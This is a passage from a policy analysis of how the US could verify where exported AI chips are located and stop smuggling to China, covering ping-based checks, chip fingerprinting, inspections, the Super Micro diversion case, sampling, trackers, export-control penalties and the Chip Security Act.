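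Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million to develop and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run. In 2024, IAPS gave a lower estimate of less than $1 million to set up the whole system and maintain it for several years. It roughly calculated that each server would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to install and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. At those rates, $2.5 million a year would pay to run at least 380 servers, so the higher estimate probably assumes a much denser network.

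Both amounts are small compared with the scale of this trade. The restricted chips that Kondi traced to Chinese universities cost about $30,000 each, so $12.5 million would buy roughly 400, a tiny fraction of the number Epoch AI estimates were smuggled into China. These figures exclude the time investigators would have to spend following up suspicious readings, which could easily cost more than the servers.

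### Fingerprints as an alternative to keys

If an attacker can extract a chip's key, a verifier needs another way to recognise the chip. Tee and Happel propose using the tiny physical differences that manufacturing leaves even between chips of the same model. Their program has processing units across the chip race to read and increase a shared counter. The order in which they reach it differs from chip to chip, so a record of that order serves as a fingerprint.

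A user could easily record and replay a single fingerprint, so the program also takes a random number, or seed. Each seed produces a different fingerprint by changing which threads race and how long each one waits. Before the sale, the manufacturer records the chip's fingerprints for many seeds. After the sale, the landmark sends the chip one of these seeds that it has not used before and compares the resulting fingerprint with the recorded one.

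Tee and Happel tested this on 24 rented H200 chips, running each chip ten times with each of two seeds. They used eight of the ten runs as the record and tried to identify the chip from the other two. A single run matched the right chip 98.8% of the time. When they took the better match from two runs, they made no errors, although with so few chips the true accuracy could be as low as 98.5%. If the single-run error rate held for the 100,000 GPUs in Fleet Intelligence, each round of checks would produce about 1,200 wrong matches. The rate might well rise, since a larger collection is more likely to contain similar chips.

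Recording would also take time. Each run lasted about 2.9 seconds. A daily check for five years would use more than 1,800 seeds, so at eight runs per seed the manufacturer would need about 12 hours for each chip.

The length of a run is a more serious problem for locating the chip. A 1% variation in running time is 29 ms, longer than the minimum round trip between Singapore and Shenzhen. Tee and Happel recognise that the running time must be consistent and that a user must not be able to shorten it. Until someone achieves both, the fingerprint may show which chip answered but cannot reliably show how far away it was. Tee and Happel also have not yet tested whether a fingerprint survives transport, restarts and changes in temperature, or whether a user could simulate a chip well enough to produce its answers.

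Alpay and Alpay fingerprint a GPU differently, by measuring how long each of its processing units takes to reach different parts of its memory. Their program condenses the results into a small certificate that anyone can check without a GPU. The pattern was very stable over six hours at full load on an RTX 5090, with a typical variation of 0.025% of the average access time. Memory layout also distinguished a V100, an H200 and a B200, so the method could expose an older chip substituted for a newer one.

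Their headline accuracy of 100% comes from assigning measurements from 358 processing units to the correct one of two chips, an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000. These are different products, and the researchers say the test does not establish whether the method can tell apart two chips of the same model. A smuggler could leave behind a substitute of the same model, so Tee and Happel's smaller accuracy figure is more relevant.

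Alpay and Alpay argue that the fingerprint ties the location to the chip. In their experiment, however, the timed replies came from the host's network connection, and the program measured the fingerprint separately. The hash that joined the two records can reveal a later change to either one, but it does not prove that one machine produced both.

The researchers also designed the system for customers who want to check a cloud provider and have every reason to run the program honestly. But under export controls, the person running it may have something to hide. The researchers limit their claims to cooperative hosts and consider Nvidia's attestation stronger where it is available. For now, fingerprints are more promising as a second check on a chip's key than as a replacement for it.

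### GPS, network location and sealed hardware

Other ways of finding a device are far more precise than timing. IAPS gives these typical ranges:

| Method | Precision | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | 3–100 m | An antenna with a clear view of the sky |
| Network-based location | 50–500 m in most cities | Nearby transmitters at known positions, and usually an antenna |
| Ping-based verification | 10–1,000 km | Landmark servers and a chip that can sign |

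GPS depends on the device to report its own position, and ordinary GPS signals are easy to imitate. Data centre walls and equipment also often block them. Some newer satellite signals, such as the authenticated ones from Europe's Galileo system, are harder to falsify. O'Gara and colleagues think these could be useful at sites near a restricted border, where timing checks help least, although the owner would have to install an antenna.

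Network-based location compares what a device can detect, such as Wi-Fi networks or phone masts, with a map of where they are. An engineer quoted by Semiconductor Engineering pointed out that such maps go out of date and that building the feature into chips would be expensive. A simpler version looks up the device's internet address, but *Privacy Preserving Verifiable Geofencing with Residency Proofs for Sovereign Workloads* (Krishnan, Smith and colleagues, 2026) notes that users can easily disguise this address. These methods are still useful for comparison, because an investigator has a reason to look further if a chip's internet address and the route its messages take are both inconsistent with its reply times.

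Better physical protection would reduce the risk that someone extracts the key. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) argues that this protection would make location checks much more trustworthy than on existing chips. The same design could let a chip measure its own distance from a landmark and disclose only that it was in a permitted area, which might reassure owners who do not want to reveal their sites. The Foundation for American Innovation expects tamper-proof features to need considerable research, so they are unlikely to help with chips already in use.

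A tamper-evident enclosure leaves a sign if someone opens a server, but does not stop them from opening it. Avellar and Grunewald mention that the International Atomic Energy Agency already keeps its surveillance cameras in such enclosures. A similar enclosure around a server could show that nobody had removed the chips or tried to reach their keys. Unless it also has an electronic alarm, someone has to inspect it at the data centre.

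## Physical inspections and other evidence the user does not control

A slow or missing reply can have an innocent cause, so investigators need evidence that doesn't come from the user's machines. The obvious way to get it is to inspect the chips in person.

### How a site visit works

BIS already sends officials abroad for end-use checks, and Avellar and Grunewald describe how one could work at a data centre. Before the visit, the company hands over its export licence, a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks, its shipping records and the names of the staff who will meet the inspectors. The inspectors then count the chips, read the serial numbers of a random sample and compare them with what the company reported to BIS. They take photographs that record the time and place, and write up any discrepancies.

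A visit can help even if BIS has no list of serial numbers. An inspector who knows roughly how many chips a company has bought can see whether the building could hold them all.

Avellar and Grunewald rate site visits as highly effective but also the most invasive method they compare. Visits take a lot of staff time and travel, so the two would reserve them for high-risk exports and cases where another check has found something odd. BIS has little money for more visits. The administration has requested $450 million for the whole agency in 2027, and Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even this would be enough.

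A visit also covers only one day. *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology* (2026) cites a report by The Information, a technology news outlet, that smugglers dismantled data-centre equipment and shipped it to China after the chips had passed inspection. The paper is by ASF and GeoComply, a company that sells location checks. Unannounced visits make it harder to stage a display, but they don't prevent a company from moving the chips afterwards.

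### The Super Micro case

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three men connected with the American server maker Super Micro. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company and sat on its board. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Sun has since pleaded guilty, but Liaw denies the charges. No jury has yet heard the evidence, so most of what follows is the prosecutors' account.

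According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Liaw and Chang had a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call "Company-1", order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States, sent them to Taiwan and then delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in the region. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China.

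Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors do not give a total for how many reached China, but they allege that at least $510 million worth of the servers sold between late April and mid-May 2025 went there.

As Company-1's orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff suspected a problem, put shipments on hold and began audits. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, a summary of the indictment, describes how Liaw and Chang allegedly got around these checks. Both worked to lift the holds, and Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it look as though Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying. KEYT, a Californian television station, reports that one auditor was "off-site enjoying entertainment paid for" by Company-1 while Sun supplied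 photos and videos of the servers.

Those servers were dummies, non-working replicas of Super Micro's machines. Prosecutors say the group staged thousands of them where Company-1 was supposed to be storing its purchases, including for a company audit in August 2025. In December 2025, the group allegedly reused some of them for a Commerce Department inspection. Before that inspection, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers.

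Avellar and Grunewald add that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that Sun also made false statements to the Commerce officer. The Department of Justice describes the display as an "attempt" to pass the inspection, which leaves open whether the officer believed it.

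All three men were charged in March with conspiring to violate export controls, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States. On 8 October 2026, under an agreement with prosecutors, Sun pleaded guilty to those three counts and to obstruction of justice. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* notes that nobody has disclosed whether he will cooperate against the others. The court expects to sentence him on 8 September 2027.

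Liaw has pleaded not guilty and has left Super Micro's board. Chang had not appeared in court by October, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). Super Micro is not a defendant. Its chief executive says the men deceived the company, and its independent directors have opened an investigation.

Liaw's trial was due to start on 2 November 2026, according to Börse Express' *Super Micro Computer Aktie* (2026). The court has postponed it to March 2027, according to Patel's *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026). Liaw's lawyer had disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena, which might be relevant to Liaw's defence.

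The date could easily move again, because the case is growing. PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026) reports that on 8 December prosecutors unsealed an indictment alleging that a Chinese electronics executive working on behalf of Megaspeed conspired to divert servers to China. International Business Times' *Nvidia's Huang Said 'Diversion Is Not Acceptable.'* (2026) describes the indictment as an expansion of the Super Micro case. Epoch AI treated Super Micro and Megaspeed as separate cases in its smuggling estimate, so its count of known diversions is too high if some servers belong to both.

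### Why inspectors should switch machines on

A serial-number sticker identifies a server only as long as it stays on that server. Inspectors who compare stickers with a list will approve a dummy server that has the right stickers, and checking more stickers will not help.

A dummy would fail as soon as someone tried to start it. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether equipment works and check the labels for signs of tampering. For stronger evidence, they suggest quickly screening chips by serial number and then confirming a sample by attestation, which requires the chips to be powered on. The indictment concerns Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200 chips, all of which support attestation.

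Attestation would also expose a company that borrowed working servers to show inspectors, if BIS had a record linking each chip's printed serial number to the key inside the chip. Without that record, the inspector would learn that a chip was genuine, but not that it was the one on the licence.

Servers in a warehouse are hard to test because one with eight of these chips can draw around 10 kilowatts, and a storage building may not have the power or cooling to run it. Inspectors could instead pick a few servers and follow them to a data centre that can. They should also ask why the servers are in storage. AI chips lose value quickly as newer ones appear, so a company that has spent $2.5 billion on them would normally want to start using them quickly.

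A dummy server can't send signed telemetry, so if Company-1 had been required to report, its servers would have sent no reports from the spring of 2025, months before either inspection. Company-1 could have said the servers were still in their boxes. BIS could then have set a deadline for switching them on, which would have been much harder to meet with replicas.

Several of the alleged deceptions targeted people, so better equipment would not have solved every problem. An auditor who accepts photographs from the company under audit is trusting that company to be honest. Super Micro also conducted the audits itself, and prosecutors accuse one of its most senior executives of undermining them. Avellar and Grunewald discuss having BIS accredit outside auditors, a system that does not yet exist. This would give auditors some independence from the sales staff, although outside auditors can also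 accept hospitality.

### How many chips to check

Inspectors do not need to test every chip. Suppose a fraction *f* of a company's chips is missing and an inspector checks *n* of them at random. The probability of finding at least one missing chip is:

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If a fraction *f* of a company's chips are missing, the probability that *n* random checks all land on chips that are present is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. If 5% are missing, 59 checks have a 95% chance of detecting at least one missing chip, whether the company has 5,000 chips or 100,000.

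Smaller losses take more checks to find. If only 1% of the chips are missing, the inspector needs 299 checks for the same 95% probability. Bloomberg's figures for Megaspeed left about 50,000 of 136,000 processors unaccounted for, and if all of those were missing, seven random checks would have been enough to reach that probability.

The inspector has to choose which chips to check from a list of those that should be there, because picking from the racks can never reveal a missing one. The checks also have to be spread across many servers. Smugglers tend to move whole servers, so checking all 64 chips in eight servers is more like making eight checks than 64. If 5% of the servers were missing, eight checks would find a gap only about 34% of the time.

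The formula also assumes that nobody can fool the check, and this matters more than the sample size. If a forged label fooled the inspector nine times out of ten, 59 checks would have only a 26% chance of succeeding, and the inspector would need about 600 to get back to 95%. If the forgery always worked, the chance would be zero however many labels the inspector read. Switching on and challenging a few dozen chips therefore gives inspectors better evidence than reading thousands of labels.

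### Video checks

Video is cheaper than sending people. Avellar and Grunewald describe two versions, and rate both as moderately effective.

One approach uses fixed cameras in the data centre, which are intrusive to install but require little from the staff afterwards. Each camera holds a cryptographic certificate, so the inspector can tell which device the footage came from. Each is also in view of at least one other camera, so anyone who interferes with it is filmed. A laser scanner can also detect movement around the equipment, so a cheat would have to deceive two kinds of sensor at once.

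In the other version, an employee walks through the building with a camera while a remote inspector gives directions. The inspector might ask the employee to hold up a code, go to a particular rack or open a server. The employee doesn't know the requests in advance, so a recording is hard to pass off as live video. This method needs no permanent equipment, but it takes up staff time and shows outsiders more of the building.

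In either version, the user could fool the inspector with fake video, which AI can now generate convincingly in real time. Unpredictable requests and signed footage make this harder but not impossible. A real video of a dummy server would be just as misleading, so the inspector should ask for a live attestation too.

One advantage of fixed cameras over a visit is that they keep running after the inspectors leave. In the Super Micro case, surveillance cameras recorded the preparations that the Commerce officer was not supposed to see.

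Cameras cover only declared sites. Avellar and Grunewald cite Iraq, where the International Atomic Energy Agency failed to detect a secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s, partly because it relied heavily on inspecting known facilities. A camera in a Malaysian data centre could similarly miss an undeclared warehouse nearby.

### Asking for chips back at random

BIS could inspect chips without a site visit by having owners send them in. Avellar and Grunewald, drawing on CNAS (2023), propose that BIS pick serial numbers at random from a central register and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff there would check each chip and return it. A late, missing or altered chip would lead to an investigation or a site visit.

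This saves the inspector a journey and keeps strangers out of the data centre, though the owner temporarily loses the use of the chip. BIS could lend a replacement from a reserve stock. The embassies would need secure storage and trained staff, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. BIS could make returns a condition of export licences.

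Avellar and Grunewald argue that returns would add only a small fraction to the swaps that data centres already make when chips fail. That depends on how many chips the owner has. At the failure rate they cite, an owner of 100,000 chips replaces about 450 a year, so 59 returns would be a modest addition. An owner of 10,000 replaces about 45, so 59 returns would more than double the work, though they would still affect fewer than 1% of the chips.

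An owner might send back a replica or a different chip marked with the right serial number. The embassy could detect either by powering the chip on and checking its key. The deadline is a weaker safeguard, since goods can cross much of Asia in a day and a smuggler might bring back a single chip in time. Avellar and Grunewald would require owners to use an established courier, whose records would show where the parcel started. A smuggler would also struggle to retrieve dozens of chips at once from a working cluster in China.

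### Shipping records

Checking documents is the least intrusive method. An auditor picks a sample of chips and traces them through the paperwork from the manufacturer to the data centre. The auditor first compares the licence, export filing, invoice, purchase order and end-user statement, which should agree on the parties, quantities and destination. The auditor then checks whether the goods moved as declared, using the carrier's tracking data, the air waybill or bill of lading, and the warehouse's records of what arrived. Avellar and Grunewald think language models could do much of the reading.

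They rate the method's effectiveness as low, because people can forge documents and hide behind complicated company structures. Prosecutors allege both false records and false leases in the Super Micro case. But some documents are harder for a user to falsify than others. A company can falsify its own warehouse log alone, but it would need someone else's help to change an airline's tracking data or a foreign customs record.

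Kondi used such records to find smuggling routes without access to any chips. They are most useful when they can contradict a specific claim. If a company's telemetry places 500 servers in Johor and a carrier's records show 500 similar crates leaving for Hong Kong, investigators can ask about the discrepancy. Records are less useful after the last shipment, and useless if the smuggler drives the servers across a border without declaring them.

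### Hidden trackers

US authorities have hidden trackers in some shipments to follow the servers directly. According to *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (The Nation Thailand, 2025), which carries a Reuters report, officials use them only for shipments already under investigation that they think might go to China. *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (Reason, 2025) names Dell, Super Micro, Nvidia and AMD as companies whose shipments the authorities have tracked.

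Crouse writes that some shipments contained several trackers, including some inside the servers, and that a few of the trackers were as large as a smartphone. At least one case dates from 2024. BIS, Homeland Security Investigations and the FBI may all be involved, though none of them would comment. Law enforcement agencies had previously tracked other restricted goods, such as aircraft parts, in the same way.

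Unlike ping-based verification, a tracker works while a server is in a crate. It doesn't need the buyer's cooperation, because the buyer doesn't know about it. The device is presumably cheap compared with a server. Choosing the right shipment, getting access to it and having someone follow the signal cost more than the device.

Anyone who finds a tracker can remove it or leave it behind. Repacking servers in unmarked boxes, as Company-1's shipper allegedly did, would remove a tracker in the original packaging but not one inside the server. Now that the use of trackers is public, smugglers have more reason to open the servers and look for them. Covert tracking also makes foreign customers more suspicious of American hardware, so it is better suited to a few investigations than to routine monitoring of every buyer.

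### CSET's comparison of costs

In October 2026 CSET published a study comparing five ways to locate a chip: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. Mail-in inspections resemble the random returns described above, and geolocation includes GPS, network-based methods and ping-based verification. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, told Tavenner that an effective method has to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based verification met all four criteria. The other methods were not secure enough, and some were also not accurate or verifiable enough.

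This largely matches Avellar and Grunewald's ratings, except on random returns:

| Method | Intrusiveness (Avellar and Grunewald) | Effectiveness (Avellar and Grunewald) | Meets all four CSET criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site visit | High | High | Yes |
| Fixed cameras | Moderate, during set-up | Medium | No |
| Guided video walkthrough | Moderate | Medium | No |
| Random return | Moderate | High | No |
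| Ping-based verification | Low | High | Yes |

The disagreement over returns probably depends on how embassy staff check the chips. Staff who only read the label could accept a substitute, but they would be much harder to deceive if they tested the chip's key. Site visits have the same weakness, and after the Super Micro case they don't seem secure unless inspectors switch on some of the hardware.

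The CSET researchers then compared the two methods that passed by simulating more than 10 million scenarios, estimating what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Physical inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based verification in any scenario.

That result is strong, but the number of scenarios makes it sound more certain than it is. The millions of model runs show that it holds across the range of assumptions the researchers chose, but those assumptions could be wrong. Ping-based verification is also still untested at scale. Feldgoise himself said the method has serious limitations, and he considers the amount of smuggling that location checks would deter "unknowable".

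The researchers therefore recommend that BIS at first accept any method that meets the four criteria. They also see physical inspections as a useful supplement to ping-based verification, especially for following up on suspicious results. Detections per dollar is a poor measure of the value of inspections in that role, because a late ping reply may be cheap to detect but is only a lead, while an inspector who opens a crate can testify about what was inside.

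## Which laws a false report breaks, and the penalties

US law has no specific offence of falsifying chip telemetry. BIS and prosecutors would have to use broader rules against lying to the government and evading export controls. Whether those rules cover a false report depends largely on who was meant to receive it. If a licence requires a user to report a chip's location to BIS, reporting a false one is a clear violation, while sending the same false location to Nvidia under a voluntary scheme may only breach a contract.

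### What the EAR forbid

Section 764.2 of the EAR lists the ways a person can violate the regulations. These are the most relevant to telemetry:

| Paragraph | What it forbids | Example |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Prohibited conduct | Doing what the EAR or a licence forbids, or failing to do what it requires | A data centre stops sending location readings that its licence requires |
| (b) Causing or aiding | Helping, inducing or permitting someone else's violation | A contractor changes site labels for a customer who has moved servers to China |
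| (e) Acting with knowledge | Buying, selling, moving, concealing, using or servicing an item while knowing of a violation involving it | A reseller learns that servers are in China illegally and sells them anyway |
| (g) Misrepresentation | Making false statements to the government, or concealing material facts from it | An operator reports that servers in Shenzhen are in Johor |
| (h) Evasion | Doing anything with intent to evade the controls | An operator leaves a substitute chip behind to answer location checks |
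| (i) Reporting and records | Failing to make required reports or keep required records | An operator deletes location logs that it had to keep |

Paragraph (g) fits a false report most closely. It applies whether the statement reaches BIS directly or "indirectly through any other person". The statement must be connected to an investigation, an export document, a required report, or an export or other activity subject to the EAR. A fact is material if it could influence an official decision. A false location easily meets that test, but a false temperature usually would not unless someone were using it to make an imitation chip look real.

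The same paragraph treats a statement as continuing in effect, so a company that told BIS its servers would stay in Johor must notify BIS in writing if that changes. It can therefore break the law by moving the servers without telling BIS, even if nobody alters the telemetry. This helps investigators who can show that servers moved but not who altered the data. It helps less where the seller needed no licence, because the buyer may never have told BIS where the servers would go.

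Breaking a licence condition violates paragraph (a). The licence holder is responsible for the conditions unless BIS assigns one to somebody else, and the holder is often the exporter, not the data centre. If BIS wants to hold the data centre responsible for sending telemetry, it should explicitly assign that condition to the data centre.

Evasion requires intent, and paragraph (e) requires knowledge, but BIS can impose civil penalties for many other violations without proving either. A federal appeals court upheld this approach in *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993), under the statute that preceded ECRA. An operator who forgets to update a site label may therefore commit a civil violation if the label was part of a required report. BIS considers intent when deciding whether to pursue a case and how large a penalty to seek.

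### What counts as knowledge

Under the EAR, a person has knowledge of something if they are certain of it or aware of a "high probability" that it is true. BIS can infer that awareness from evidence that the person consciously disregarded known facts or wilfully avoided learning them. An exporter can therefore be held responsible even if nobody told it outright that a customer was smuggling.

Suppose an exporter receives daily readings from a customer's 500 servers, and 400 of them stop reporting within an hour. The customer blames a network failure. If the servers are still not reporting a month later and the exporter ships another order without asking for evidence, the exporter would struggle to claim that it did not know of a problem.

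BIS also tells exporters not to "self-blind", or "cut off the flow of information" that normally reaches them. Its guidance gives the example of a company that tells its sales staff to discourage customers from discussing how they will use a product. An exporter that turned off location reports after seeing suspicious ones would be doing much the same. BIS would usually treat a policy of avoiding bad news as a reason for a heavier penalty.

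The guidance less clearly covers an exporter that never turned the reports on, because no information was reaching the company for it to cut off. This gives sellers a reason to avoid voluntary telemetry, since a suspicious reading could make their next sale illegal. It could also stop them from repairing or updating the chips, because paragraph (e) covers servicing. A legal requirement to collect the data would remove that incentive.

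An exporter that received convincing false telemetry, with normal readings every day, has a good argument that it did not know about the diversion. A dishonest exporter could make the same argument, so investigators would need evidence that it knew the readings were false or helped falsify them.

### Civil and criminal penalties

ECRA sets the maximum civil penalty for each violation at $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The Commerce Department raised the fixed amount to $374,474 in January 2025. That still seems to be the figure in 2026, because agencies calculate the yearly increase from October's consumer price index, and the government shutdown kept the October 2025 index from being published.

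For AI chips, twice the transaction value will usually exceed the fixed amount. Kondi found Chinese universities paying roughly $30,000 a chip, and at that price it does so for any sale of seven or more chips. A sale of 1,000 chips at that price would allow a penalty of up to $60 million.

The "transaction" is harder to identify when the violation is a false report. BIS could argue that the report concerned the original sale and base the penalty on the value of the chips. The operator could reply that it sent the report a year later and sold nothing by doing so. If that argument succeeded, the penalty would be limited to $374,474 per violation. Even then, if BIS treated each report as a separate violation, a year of false daily reports could expose the operator to about $137 million. BIS would probably charge far fewer violations, but the possibility gives it a strong position in settlement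 talks.

To convict someone under ECRA, prosecutors must prove that the person acted wilfully, which generally means knowing that the conduct was illegal. A convicted individual can receive up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. A court may set a higher fine under a general federal statute, up to twice what the offender gained or others lost. ECRA also provides for forfeiture of the crime's proceeds and any property used in it.

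Prosecutors can add more general charges, as they did in the Super Micro case:

| Crime | What prosecutors must prove | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | A person knowingly and wilfully lied about, or concealed, a material fact in a matter within federal jurisdiction | 5 years |
| Conspiracy | People agreed to commit a federal crime or defraud the United States, and at least one of them acted on it | 5 years |
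| Smuggling from the United States | A person knowingly exported goods illegally, or handled them before export knowing of that plan | 10 years |
| Obstruction by falsifying records | A person falsified, concealed or destroyed a record to impede a federal investigation or the handling of a federal matter | 20 years |

The obstruction statute may be the most useful of these laws against false telemetry. A location log is a record, and the statute covers anyone who falsifies one in anticipation of an investigation. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the person meant to obstruct federal officials. An employee who changed a label only to hide a mistake from a manager would not violate the statute.

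The smuggling statute is a worse fit. It covers goods leaving the United States and conduct before they leave, so it does not easily apply to a chip that has already spent a year in Malaysia. Many AI chips never enter the United States. A false report could help prove that the smugglers planned the diversion before the export, but the report itself would usually not be an act of smuggling.

Civil cases also have a lower standard of proof. BIS has to show only that a violation is more likely than not, while prosecutors have to prove a crime beyond a reasonable doubt. Unexplained ping readings might therefore be enough to support a civil case against a company even if they were too weak to convict a particular employee.

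### False data sent to BIS

Suppose a Malaysian company moves 500 servers to Shenzhen without authorization and falsifies the servers' reports to show them still in Johor. The move itself violates the EAR. The false reports may add further violations, depending on who receives them.

If a licence required the company to send location reports to BIS, each false report would breach both the licence condition and the ban on misrepresentation. Prosecutors could also charge whoever arranged the deception with making false statements and, if they could prove wilfulness, with violating ECRA. It should not matter that a computer sent the reports automatically. The false-statement law covers concealing a fact by "any trick, scheme, or device", which describes altered telemetry fairly well.

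If the company instead stopped reporting, BIS would have no false statement to rely on, but it could prove a breach of the licence condition with little more than the licence and the gap in the record. However, a gap caused by a server crash would also breach the condition.

BIS could write the condition to distinguish honest operators from dishonest ones, for example by giving the operator three days to restore reporting or explain the gap in writing. An honest operator could do this fairly easily, but a dishonest one would have to admit that the servers were missing, ignore the deadline or sign a false explanation. A signed explanation is also much easier to link to a person than a missing reading.

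### False data sent to an exporter

If the company sends its false reports to the American exporter, which forwards them to BIS, the company still breaks the ban on misrepresentation, which covers false statements made through another person. A separate federal statute treats someone who wilfully causes another person to commit a criminal act as if they had committed it themselves. The company could therefore be guilty even if the exporter believed the data.

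The Supreme Court considered a similar case in *United States v. Yermian* (1984). Esmail Yermian lied on a security questionnaire for his employer, a defence contractor, which sent it to the Defense Department. He admitted the lies but said he had not known that the government would receive them. The Court held that prosecutors did not have to prove he actually knew. It left open whether they must prove that he should have known, because the jury had found that he should have.

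An exporter can avoid most of that uncertainty by stating in its contract, and wherever the customer enters data, that BIS may receive the reports. The notice costs almost nothing and would make it hard for the customer to claim it thought it was only filling in a maintenance record.

The honest exporter faces less legal risk, although it has given BIS false information and BIS can in principle seek a civil penalty without proving that the exporter knew. BIS would have good reason not to penalise a company that someone else had deceived, because doing so would discourage exporters from passing data on. But if the exporter sees signs of falsification and continues to forward the reports without comment, or sells the customer more servers, it may be acting with knowledge.

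The misrepresentation charge is weaker if the exporter keeps the reports and BIS never receives them. BIS could still pursue the company for illegally moving the chips and for evasion, since sending false locations to an exporter is strong evidence of intent to hide a diversion.

### False data sent to a chip designer

A voluntary scheme such as Fleet Intelligence is the hardest of the three cases, because lying to Nvidia, a private company, is not in itself lying to the US government. If the Malaysian company had moved its servers to Shenzhen, the false reports would still be acts of evasion, and anyone who knowingly helped to produce them could be liable for aiding the violation. But BIS would have to prove the diversion or the intent to evade, as well as the false report.

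Suppose instead that the servers never left Johor, and the operator falsified their activity data to keep Nvidia from seeing how busy they were. The operator has probably not violated the EAR, because it had no diversion to hide and no duty to report to BIS. Nvidia might have a contract claim. This distinction is sensible, but it means that false telemetry in a voluntary scheme gives investigators only a reason to look for an offence.

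Nvidia's new requirement for foreign neoclouds falls between a voluntary scheme and a legal duty. A neocloud that falsifies its data could foresee that the data might reach BIS, because Nvidia has linked the requirement to BIS audits. If the data does reach BIS, the case looks much like the one involving an exporter.

Prosecutors might also consider wire fraud charges, which carry up to 20 years in prison. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court held that lying to induce someone into a transaction can be fraud even if the liar does not intend to cause a financial loss. Such a charge could apply to a company that sends Nvidia false locations so that Nvidia will keep selling it chips. It would be harder to apply to a company that already had all the chips it wanted.

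### The Chip Security Act and its legal status

The Chip Security Act would make part of this voluntary reporting a legal requirement. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the original bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Chip Security Act*) in May 2025. Later that year he drafted a version for the previous annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, 2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised bill in March 2026, and in June Huizenga offered another revision for the current defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

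The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), on 8 December. According to *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026), a report in the South Korean newspaper Busan Ilbo, the bill includes the Chip Security Act and would require exported data-centre AI chips to have mechanisms for detecting diversion. As of 9 December, the House and Senate still had to pass the bill and the president had to sign it. The details below come from the June amendment, and negotiators may have changed some of them.

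The reporting duty has changed considerably since the first version:

| | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee version | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for requiring chip security mechanisms | 180 days | One year | One year |
| What triggers a report to BIS | Credible information about a wrong location, a wrong user or tampering | A mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted to a destination of concern | Same as in March |
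| Must Commerce create the reporting duty? | Yes | Yes | No |

The March version required a final rule that "includes" a reporting requirement, but under the June amendment the final rule "may include" one. Commerce could therefore require every exported chip to have a security mechanism without requiring anyone to tell BIS when the mechanism detected a problem. The March wording is taken from *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a critique by a writer who acknowledges having no legal experience.

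### What would trigger a report

Under the May 2025 bill, a company would have to report once it had credible information that something was wrong. If a smuggler switched off a chip's telemetry, that might not be enough, because the exporter could reasonably decide that it had learned nothing about where the chip was.

The June amendment would allow Commerce to require a report to BIS whenever a mechanism could not confirm that a chip had stayed out of a prohibited destination. The report would be due after a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. This would suit cases of withheld telemetry better, because the company could not use the lack of data from the chip as a reason not to report.

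The same trigger could produce many reports about chips that had not moved. IAPS expected the strictest ping-based test to fail perhaps more than half the time. If the test could not rule out China for half of 100,000 honestly operated chips, BIS would receive 50,000 such reports. Commerce would need to let owners use a second method, such as an inspection, before it counted a poor connection as a failure.

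A successful falsification might trigger nothing, because the mechanism detects no problem if a substitute chip answers correctly. The June amendment partly addresses this by including cases with evidence of tampering, and it lists attempts to "disable, spoof, falsify, manipulate, mislead, or circumvent" a mechanism. Someone still has to find that evidence, so inspections and shipping records would remain important after the act took effect.

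The later trigger is also narrower in one respect. The May 2025 bill covered diversion to any user or location not named in the licence application, but the June amendment covers only diversion to a "destination of concern", meaning a country under a US arms embargo or another that Commerce designates. An unauthorized transfer between two Malaysian companies would have triggered a report under the original bill but might not under the amendment.

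Remote use by a Chinese company would also be outside the trigger if the chips stayed in Malaysia. The defence bill would separately make Commerce require a licence for remote access to AI chips, according to Shepardson and Freifeld. Busan Ilbo adds that the requirement would apply above a certain scale.

### Deadlines and what Commerce could choose

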